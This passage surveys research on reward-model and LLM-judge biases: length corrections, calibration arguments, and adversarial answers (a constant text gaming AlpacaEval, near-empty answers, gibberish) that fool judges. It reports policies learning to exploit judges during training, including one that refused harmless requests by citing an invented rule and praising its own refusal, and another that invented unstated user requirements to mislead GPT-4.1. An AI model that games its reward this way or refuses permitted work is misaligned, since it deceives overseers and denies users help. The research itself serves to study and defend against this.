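Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against the critic's score with four amounts of correction to see how a policy responds to the remaining length dependence. For these runs they fitted a new offset curve, using only solutions that had finished within the token limit. The full curve lowered the scores of the shortest tenth of solutions by 0.108 and raised those of the longest tenth by 0.129. One run applied none of the curve, one applied all of it, and the other two applied it up to a certain length and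 held the offset constant for longer solutions.

The strength of a correction here is the spread of the offsets among eight solutions to the same problem, divided by the average score gap between correct and incorrect solutions (0.256). A strength of 56% doesn't mean the correction removed 56% of the bias. Accuracy in the table is the share of correct solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

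| Strength of the correction | Training steps | Change in solution length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The starting policy scored 21.2%, and a policy trained on the checking program's verdicts peaked at 25.0%. Without a correction, the policy exploited the critic's original bias and shortened its solutions. With the full correction, it lengthened them until 97% reached the training limit of 5,120 tokens. Its accuracy peaked higher than in any other run, but was lower than in all of them by the end.

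The size of the offsets helps explain the lengthening. The correction added 0.237 points more to solutions in the longest tenth than to those in the shortest, almost as much as the average gap between an incorrect solution and a correct one. On solutions like those used for the fit, this compensated for the critic's tendency to mark down longer solutions. But as the policy's solutions grew longer, the critic's uncorrected score did not fall to match, and its mean stayed within 0.075 of the true share of correct solutions throughout the run. The correction then had little bias left to compensate for, so it rewarded length.

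At step 250, the critic's mean uncorrected score was 0.049 above the share of correct solutions. If the correction also added the full 0.129 to nearly every solution's score, the corrected score was about 0.18 too high on average, up from close to zero at the start.

Li and colleagues read samples of 256 solutions to find out what filled the extra length. At the start, a solution stated its final answer 1.8 times on average. The average rose to 4.1 when accuracy peaked and to 68 at step 250. By then, 91% of solutions never closed their reasoning section. The number of restatements tracked the fall in accuracy on the competition problems much more closely than length did.

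Accuracy on the training problems did not collapse in the same way. In the samples, it was 43% at the start, 53% at the peak and 50% at step 250. The harm appeared on new problems, where solutions could run to 12,288 tokens. On the training problems, the score became inflated without a clear loss of quality.

Length and accuracy moved together as the correction grew stronger, so we can't tell from the table whether longer solutions caused the higher peak or the later decline. Each setting had only one run, and the run without a correction was also the shortest. The runs had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved. The accuracy figures are also noisy, since the runs' first evaluations ranged from 20.0% to 24.2% even though every run began from the same policy. The rise and fall in accuracy under the full correction is too large to be noise of this size, and it happened again (28.3%,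 then 15.8%) when Li and colleagues computed the policy's updates a different way.

These runs are the clearest case of a policy exploiting what remained of a bias that the correction targeted. However, the judge was a critic of mathematics solutions. It was trained on earlier solutions by the same model, and its scores predict an outcome that a program can check. A judge of essays or advice may make quite different errors.

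### A pass mark in place of a score

Li and colleagues recommend another version of the reward, which is 1 if the corrected score is above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. They chose this threshold so that the share of passing solutions matched the share of correct ones in the 512 solutions used for the fit. The reward matched the checking program's result for 93.4% of those solutions.

A pass mark limits what a policy can gain from length, because a solution that passes earns nothing more for a higher score. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, mean solution length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Over the last ten evaluations, the policies from these runs averaged 22.1% on AIME 2026, compared with 22.5% for the policy trained on the program's verdicts. They trailed that policy by about 2.4 points on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

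The reward still became inflated. The share of passing solutions exceeded the share of correct ones by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300. Meanwhile, the share of correct solutions rose from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. The reward thus rose by roughly six points, only one or two of which came from more correct solutions. With the program's verdicts as the reward, the share of correct solutions rose further, from 52.2% to 55.8%.

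This supports the claim more directly than the length results do. Training raised the average error, which the pass mark had brought close to zero. The critic still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about as well as before. Li and colleagues attribute the inflation to the fixed pass mark, which let through more incorrect solutions as the policy moved toward solutions that the critic scores highly. When the checking program supplied the reward for a random half of the solutions, the gap on the other half grew to only 2.6 points. The policies still improved slowly while their scores became inflated.

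The length correction matters here too. In a run with a pass mark of 0.6 and no length correction, solutions became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy dropped by about 4 points. The main runs combined a pass mark with a stronger length correction (91% on the same scale) than any of the four runs without a pass mark, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the pass mark.

### A length penalty and overconfident answers

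A correction for length can also change seemingly unrelated biases. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general chat prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more robust reward models in JudgeBiasBench. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting.

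They then asked the policies 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
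| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. The changes are statistically significant only at the larger penalty. Even there, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. How often the policies gave up a correct answer when a user objected did not change significantly.

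Lamparth and colleagues classify this as bias substitution. They suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which takes up words and which reward models tend to score lower anyway. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the claim that reward models score hedging lower. All five reward models in its tests, including the one used here, scored a blunt wrong answer above the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt.

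The figures fit this account only partly. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 before the penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Confidence rose by 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. A preference for confident wording doesn't by itself explain the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the judge's preference for confidence drove the change. They also did not count refusals, though they think refusals are an unlikely explanation.

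The penalty was also not fitted to the judge's length bias, so it was not an average correction. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and even the smaller penalty made them shorter than before training. The experiment shows that correcting for one bias can worsen another kind of behavior, but the cause could equally be that the penalty was too strong. It supports the claim less strongly than the critic experiment does.

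An earlier experiment with a fixed length penalty had a similar result. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues found in 2025 that the penalized policy's answers still got worse late in training, which they traced to overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues did not measure whether the policy refused more often than one trained without the penalty.

### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

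Biases interact when the features behind them are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues work this out for features that follow bell curves, and a small example shows the effect. Let L be the length of an answer and C its confidence, both in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean for the prompt. Suppose long answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.6. Neither feature affects true quality, but the judge rewards both, so the residual is

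e = 0.5 · L + 0.5 · C

Optimization shifts each feature's mean by the reward weight times the feature's covariance with the score. At a reward weight of 2, mean confidence rises by 2 · (0.5 − 0.6 · 0.5) = 0.4 standard deviations, and mean length rises by the same amount.

The full effect of length is 0.5, which a developer can measure by varying length with everything else held fixed, for instance by rewriting answers. Fitting a line to the residuals on length alone gives a slope of only 0.2, because the lower confidence of long answers hides part of the length bias.

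| Subtracted from the score | Change in mean length | Change in mean confidence | Mean residual after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 · L | 0 | +0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 · L | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.50 |

Both corrections make the policy more confident. Subtracting the fitted slope still helps overall, reducing the mean residual by a fifth. Subtracting the true effect of length makes matters worse, even though it is the more accurate estimate of the bias. The judge's bias toward length had been limiting the effect of its bias toward confidence, which had its full effect once the length bias was removed. Removing a length term with coefficient a shifts the mean of the other feature by −λ · ρ · a, where λ is the reward weight and ρ is the correlation between the two features, so there is no shift if they are uncorrelated.

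Real answers show such correlations. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a conflict online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Removing a judge's preference for longer answers could therefore make flattery more common, although something other than flattery increased in the penalty experiment.

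The same calculation separates two reasons a feature can become more common. The corrected judge may reward the feature itself, or the feature may tend to appear in short answers, which the correction favors. The policy is exploiting an error that the correction left behind only in the first case. To tell which case applies, a developer has to check whether the corrected score still rises with the feature among answers of the same length.

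### Two length corrections under best-of-64

Fein et al. and Lamparth et al. both report a test of two published length corrections on five reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 512 instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. For each prompt, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, before and after correction.

Huang and colleagues had published one of the corrections in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve of score against length, using answers to many prompts, and subtracts that curve from the scores. It uses no human labels.

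Fein and colleagues developed the other correction, which changes a reward model's internal activations. The model turns each answer into a vector of activations, h, and computes the score from it. Fein and colleagues separately average the vectors of long and short answers to the same prompts, take the difference between the two averages, and scale it to length one to get a direction p. Before the model computes a score, they replace h with h − (p · h) · p, which removes the part of h that lies along p.

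The fitted curve did very well by its own standard, cutting the average size of the correlation between score and length over all AlpacaEval answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the five models, a preference for longer answers turned into a preference for shorter ones.

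For example, suppose answers to essay prompts average 400 words and a score of 6, while answers to factual questions average 100 words and a score of 3. Among answers to the same prompt, the score rises by only 0.2 points per 100 words. If most of the variation in length is between the two kinds of prompt, the fitted curve rises by nearly one point per 100 words. Subtracting it leaves almost no overall correlation between length and score, but among answers to the same prompt, the corrected score falls by almost 0.8 points per 100 words.

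The table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen with the corrected model to those chosen with the original, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | With fitted curve | With direction removed | Win rate, fitted curve | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
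| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Correcting with the fitted curve made the chosen answers significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two others. Removing the direction made them better for four models and worse for one. Most of these changes were small.

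The correlation with length that remained after correction poorly predicted whether a model's choices improved. Skywork Qwen 0.6B's choices improved even though the fitted curve left it with the largest correlation in the table. Removing the direction brought the AllenAI model's correlation close to zero, but its choices got worse by more than any other model's. Part of the correlation may exist because longer answers are sometimes better, and the win rate comes from a language-model judge that adjusts imperfectly for length.

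GSM8K avoids these problems, since each answer is either right or wrong. Here the fitted curve nearly eliminated DeBERTa's strong preference for longer answers to the same problem, but it created or strengthened such a preference in the other four models. Hard problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, in which case subtracting the overall trend would reward length. The curve lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. It changed the other four models' accuracy by 0.6 points or less, with a slight improvement in one, although most of their correlations with length had shifted about as much as the AllenAI model's. Removing the direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the others' by at most 0.2 points.

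The AllenAI result on GSM8K is the strongest evidence here that the errors a correction leaves can cause harm. By its own measure, the fitted curve had removed nearly all of the average length dependence, but selection then exploited the dependence that remained within each problem. Lamparth and colleagues tracked no bias other than length, so they leave open whether the worse results on AlpacaEval reflect a shift to another bias or overcorrection. They also kept the number of candidates at 64, so their test can't show whether a corrected judge's choices get worse as optimization pressure rises.

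The researchers who ran the comparison had also developed the method that did better in it. They used the fitted curve at its standard strength, but Huang and colleagues allow developers to adjust that strength for each set of prompts, and a tuned curve might have done better.

Training a reward model to ignore length can also lead it to penalize length. Fein and colleagues gave the same five models arithmetic solutions in three forms: correct and concise, correct but wordy, and incorrect. DeBERTa, the oldest model, strongly favored wordy solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to prevent that preference, were more likely to choose an incorrect solution over a correct one if the correct one was wordy. This average error in the opposite direction is overcorrection in the ordinary sense, and it existed before anyone optimized a policy.

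### Corrections that improved the answers

Other experiments found that length corrections mostly help. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, compared an ordinary reward model with three corrected ones. One used a fixed length penalty, and another used ODIN, which trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. The third used their own method, which trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone and trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. The network can learn a curve of any shape. In their data, the reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a straight-line penalty would have fitted it badly.

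Zhao and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-8 and for direct preference optimization, with policies built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. Direct preference optimization trains a policy on pairs of answers without scoring new ones. For this training, they used each reward model to choose the better answer in 8,000 existing pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the policy before optimization, with GPT-4 as the judge.

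| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | Preference training, Qwen | Preference training, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Fitted curve | 72.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

The corrected models did better than the uncorrected one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The two exceptions both involve the fixed penalty, with differences under one percentage point. The method that allowed for a curved relationship did best throughout, which suggests that a correction helps more when it removes more of the length bias. With Qwen, preference training against this method's reward model also produced the best scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The fixed penalty produced lower MT-Bench scores than the uncorrected model.

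These results are evidence against the claim that correcting a judge is pointless or usually harmful, but they are weaker evidence about what happens under strong optimization. Best-of-8 moves a policy by at most about 1.2 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64. Preference training on existing pairs doesn't let a policy try new answers and reinforce the ones that the corrected model overrates. In the critic experiment, the run with the full correction also looked successful for its first 110 steps.

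## Adversarial answers that judges overrate

An adversarial answer is a worthless answer that the judge scores highly, such as an empty reply or a text that confuses the judge about what it is grading. Such answers are the extreme case of an uneven residual, because the error on them is close to the largest the scale allows while other answers are unaffected. A developer can use every answer to fit a correction for length, but has little data on adversarial answers because they almost never occur.

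Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of the 174,760 answers a small Qwen model gave to mathematics problems belonged to any of the 14 worthless kinds they studied. Suppose a judge that marks answers 1 or 0 accepted all 19. Its mean error would rise by about 0.0001, and an audit of 1,000 answers would have about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. In the earlier example, with errors on 2% of answers, an audit of that size would have contained about 20 errors. Subtracting 0.0001 from every score would restore a mean error of zero but leave an error of 0.9999 on each worthless answer.

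### A constant answer with an 86.5% win rate

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that returned the same irrelevant text for every instruction. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also outscored the best verified models on Arena-Hard-Auto (83.0 to 82.6) and MT-Bench (9.55 to 8.96 out of 10). Human raters would not prefer a text that ignores the question, so almost all of the AlpacaEval win rate was error.

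The length correction made the error larger, raising the win rate by almost ten points from a raw 76.9%. Because the constant text was short, the correction gave it extra credit for winning. But the judge's mistake came from the text's layout, not its length. The layout led the judge to misread which parts of its input were the answers. A correction for one feature can therefore increase errors with other causes when the overrated answers happen to have the trait it favors.

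This was a deliberate attack. Texts containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons. A hand-designed text reached 76.8%, and an automated search that repeatedly queried the judge raised the rate further. The search used instructions from outside the benchmark, so the text worked on questions it had not been fitted to. The judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, and this particular text may well fail against newer ones.

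### Near-empty answers accepted as correct

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that see the correct answer next to the policy's answer, which should make them much harder to fool. The judges graded ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, punctuation marks and phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The questions came from five benchmarks, three of them mathematical. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers as correct. The worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one benchmark. Agreement with humans is Cohen's kappa on 500 ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

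| Judge | Agreement with humans | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's agreement with humans on ordinary answers poorly predicts how often it accepts near-empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with humans about equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many near-empty answers as GPT-4o and five times as many as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The rates also depended on the kind of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 28% of near-empty answers on competition problems and 5% on school arithmetic, while GPT-o1 accepted 0.4% and 18%, respectively.

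The last two judges in the table, which both started as Qwen2.5-7B, show the effect of retraining. Training Multi-sub RM on 160,000 graded answers cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. For Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled incorrect. This reduced the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%, and barely changed agreement with humans. The added examples did not include the ten test answers, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

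When other researchers tried a large pool of short texts that had fooled different judges, at least one text still fooled the retrained judge on 2% to 10% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

### Searches for answers a policy might write

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) looked for texts that a policy could plausibly produce by itself. They limited the search to strings of at most seven tokens to which language models assign fairly high probability. For 22 of 24 pairings of a general-purpose judge with a benchmark, these strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions.

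That figure is an upper bound for two reasons. First, it counts a question if any string in the pool succeeds, and a pool can contain hundreds. The median single string fooled a judge on about 30% of questions. Second, the string was the whole answer. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a wrong solution, the average success rate was 58% for Omni-Judge (a specialized grader built on Llama), 28% for Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for Master-RM.

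The claim that a policy could plausibly write these strings rests on their perplexity, which is one divided by the typical probability of each token. Their perplexity ranged from about 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for strings that attackers build from a model's gradients. Strings within that range can still differ greatly in how likely a policy is to write them. A three-token string with a perplexity of 3 has a probability of one in 27, so a policy would write it almost at once. A seven-token string with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, which is too low for it to appear in any training run. These probabilities come from the models used in the search, and a policy that has learned to write full solutions may assign much lower ones.

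The other extreme is text that no ordinary policy would write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write multilingual gibberish that earns high scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. In their two main attacks, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, with averages of 33.6 and 43.8 points against 17.5 for GPT-5. Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so unfamiliar text does not score well in general. The attack required scrambling the language model's output before the reward model scored it, which no normal training setup does.

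### Does ordinary training find them?

A successful search proves that an overrated answer exists, but a policy trained in the usual way might not produce that answer often enough to learn it. This is a serious objection to using attack rates as evidence of exploitation, and training runs without planted answers are the best way to test it.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the near-empty answers when a policy they were training against Qwen2.5-72B stopped solving problems and began replying with short opening phrases. A single phrase made up 94% of the policy's output, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers.

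In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly found that extra training made a judge more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on mathematics problems, using a checking program and a small language model that judged the answers the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge, the policy's average benchmark accuracy peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. They then trained the judge on grading examples. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and its approvals were more often right. But the policy learned to earn rewards with single symbols and gibberish, and the policy's accuracy peaked at only 55.6%. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was not exploited.

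Li and colleagues both searched for strings that the judge overrates and ran ordinary training against it, so the two can be compared directly. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters against Qwen3-30B, without showing it any strings from the search. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, a set of competition problems, and three of ten on school arithmetic. Of the wrong answers that the judge accepted, 88% were empty. After they retrained the judge on strings from the search, none of the twenty runs collapsed, so retraining also protected against the empty answer, which the policy had found by itself. A policy with 7 billion parameters exploited the original judge less, getting 96 to 191 wrong answers accepted in each of three runs.

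For other judges, the search poorly predicted what happened in training. The strings fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of the questions in three of four benchmarks, but the small policy never produced them during training. The same strings fooled General-Verifier on less than 4% of questions, yet all five training runs against that judge collapsed because the policy had found a different flaw. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier sometimes generated the missing answer itself and accepted it.

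### A policy that misled its judge and other judges

In the most elaborate case, a study of reasoning judges by Liu and colleagues, the rising gold scores turned out to be partly the result of deception. The gold model, an open-weight reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Direct judges learned to predict only the score. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The judges were then used to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold model scored the policies on 1,000 new instructions.

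The table compares types of judge. Agreement is with the gold model, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Falls |
| The same, given the gold model's grading criteria for each instruction | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation first | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
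| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation first | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The successful judges had all imitated the gold model's reasoning at length. Judges that imitated a shorter version produced weaker policies, and so did the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Agreement doesn't separate the successful judges from the unsuccessful ones.

When policies were trained against the successful judges, their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from late in training by the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. In all of them, the policy refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule that forbade it and praised its own refusal. The gold model gave these answers high scores, although its prompt warned against answers designed to get high scores. Rewriting the prompt several times to target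 this pattern did not help.

The answers also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, and the benchmark can correct the scores for style. The next table gives scores for this policy, for a Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, and for o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

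| Model | Creative writing, uncorrected | Creative writing, corrected for style | Hard prompts, uncorrected | Hard prompts, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, scoring judge | 85.6% | 89.6% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| o3 | 89.3% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 86.8% |

The pairwise policy instead added requirements that the user had never stated and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own. The style correction lowered the pairwise policy's scores by 8 to 11 points, but the policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, still scored level with o3. The correction raised the other policy's scores by 4 or 5 points, much as the length correction had raised the score of the constant answer.

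Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from the gold model's reasoning makes a judge more effective by the gold model's standard. But a judge trained this way may also inherit the gold model's errors, so that both overrate the same answers. The study did not test this explanation, and shared training can't fully explain the result, since GPT-4.1 also overrated the adversarial answers. The result also varied across policies, and those built on Qwen models did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard.

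### What puts an overrated answer within reach

These runs show that ordinary training can find adversarial answers, but it doesn't always do so. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited the judge only when the researchers had planted worthless answers beforehand. Their figures help explain the difference. Without planted answers, the policy produced one worthless answer every 36 training steps, at 256 answers per step. In the runs where the policy did exploit the judge, it had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the winning kind of worthless answer. Collecting 234 at the unplanted rate would take more than 8,000 steps, even if the judge accepted every worthless answer, and the runs lasted 300. The true number would be lower, because each reward makes the next one more likely.

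Longer runs and other policies change this calculation. Each run in the reasoning-judge study produced at least 1.2 million answers, about 16 times as many as one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. Its judges also gave graded scores, so a policy could score higher with a partial version of a trick and then refine it, whereas a judge that marks answers only right or wrong gives no credit until the trick works. The weak policy that collapsed within 8,000 answers needed no trick, because a policy can easily produce an empty answer by chance.

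These runs show more exploitation than the formula for the optimal policy predicts. A correct answer and a worthless one that the judge accepts both score 1, so optimization multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If 17% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct and 0.01% are worthless but accepted, the worthless ones should never exceed 0.1% of its output. In practice they can make up almost all of it. The likely reason is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real policy learns from all prompts at once, so it is rewarded on every problem for the same worthless answer but has to learn a different correct answer for each.

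That may also be why the average error rate matters so little. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and the policy's final accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, they rigged a checker to accept any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The harm in that second set of experiments depended on the product of how often the policy used the rewarded feature at the start and how much the feature raised its reward. The policy did not exploit a feature that earned the reward only half the time.

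A policy can also learn to exploit a judge that resists attacks. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for reasoning steps that withstood gradient-based attacks but that a policy still learned to exploit during training.

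## Corrections that depend on the prompt, the answer and the score

When optimization inflates a score, the judge's highest-scoring answers are, on average, worse than their scores indicate. A developer could correct this by replacing each score with the average true quality of the answers that receive it. If the correction holds within every prompt, neither best-of-n nor the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective can inflate the score. This result has a short proof and is the best argument against the claim that optimizing against a corrected judge exploits its remaining errors.

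### Why the mean residual stays at zero

Best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum both reweight the reference policy's answers, and the weight depends only on the prompt and the score. For the KL-regularized optimum, the weight is exp(λ · s)/Z(x), where λ is again the reward weight. For best-of-n, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give it as n · Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the reference policy's answers to the prompt that score no higher, if ties are negligible. Both policies therefore have the form

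π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · w(x, s(x, y))

If two answers to the same prompt have the same score, their probabilities rise or fall by the same factor, even if one answer is excellent and the other is worthless.

Now suppose that, for each prompt, the reference policy's answers with score s are worth s on average. The judge is then calibrated within the prompt, and the mean residual at every score is zero. Optimization doesn't change the mean residual at a given score, because all answers with that score have the same weight. It only changes how common the score is. So

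mean residual under π = Σ P₀(s | x) · w(x, s) · (mean residual at score s) = 0

where the sum runs over the scores and P₀(s | x) is the share of the reference policy's answers with score s.

A correction of the overall mean guarantees much less, because it makes the residuals average zero only before selection reweights the answers. Suppose 90% of the answers to a prompt score 5 and are worth 5.2, while 10% score 8 and are worth 6.2. The residuals (score minus worth) are −0.2 and +1.8, which average zero across all the answers. Best-of-n with many candidates returns the answers that score 8, so the mean residual rises to 1.8. A calibrated judge would score the two groups 5.2 and 6.2. Selection would return the same answers, but their scores would be right on average. If the group that scored 8 were worth only 4, calibration would move it below the other group, and selection would avoid it.

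Calibration within prompts also rules out overoptimization. It makes mean quality equal to the mean score, which never falls as optimization pressure rises, so mean quality can't fall either.

Individual answers can still be badly overrated. Suppose half of the answers that score 6.2 have a true quality of 9.2 and the other half have a true quality of 3.2. The overrated half makes up 5% of the reference policy's answers but half of the selected ones. The policy moves equally toward overrated and underrated answers, and mean quality rises from 5.3 to 6.2.

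This condition differs from requiring errors to average zero at every level of quality, which did not stop quality from collapsing. Optimization selects on the score, so the errors have to cancel among answers with the same score. But calibration doesn't make a judge informative. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that a constant prediction of the average outcome is calibrated. A judge that gave every answer to a prompt the correct average for that prompt would leave the policy unchanged.

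The proof also works under a slightly weaker condition. The mean residual for a prompt can be any number, provided it is the same at every score, because an error common to all answers to a prompt does not affect the policy.

### Pooled calibration is not enough

Developers usually calibrate a judge over many prompts at once, which can hide large errors within each prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Every answer to an easy prompt is worth 7, and every answer to a hard one is worth 3. The judge gives a 6 to three quarters of the answers to easy prompts and a quarter of the answers to hard ones, and a 4 to the rest.

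| | Share scoring 6 | Share scoring 4 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 75% | 25% | 7 |
| Hard prompts | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| Average quality at that score, all prompts | 6 | 4 | |

Over all prompts, answers that score 6 have an average quality of 6, and answers that score 4 have an average quality of 4, so an audit that pooled the prompts would find perfect calibration. But for every prompt, best-of-n with many candidates returns an answer that scores 6. The mean score rises from 5 to 6, while mean quality stays at 5. In the pooled data, the score predicts quality because it indicates which prompts are easy, but best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. The fitted length curve failed under best-of-64 for the same reason.

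Real reward models do score different prompts on different scales. Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt. They therefore replace each score with the answer's rank within its prompt and call the result a calibrated reward. This is a different sense of "calibrated", because a rank doesn't indicate how good an answer is. The best of 100 worthless answers also gets the top rank. Ranking also leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so best-of-n selects the same answers as before.

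Calibrating a judge for a single prompt requires true quality labels for many answers to that prompt. A developer can't collect these for every prompt a policy will see, so the correction has to carry over from labelled prompts to similar ones.

### Few labels where the selected answers are

Calibration must also hold at the top of the score range. Best-of-256 returns an answer from the top 1/256 of the reference policy's scores about 63% of the time, but only about four of 1,000 labelled answers fall there. If the quality of answers with similar scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four labels has a standard error of half a point.

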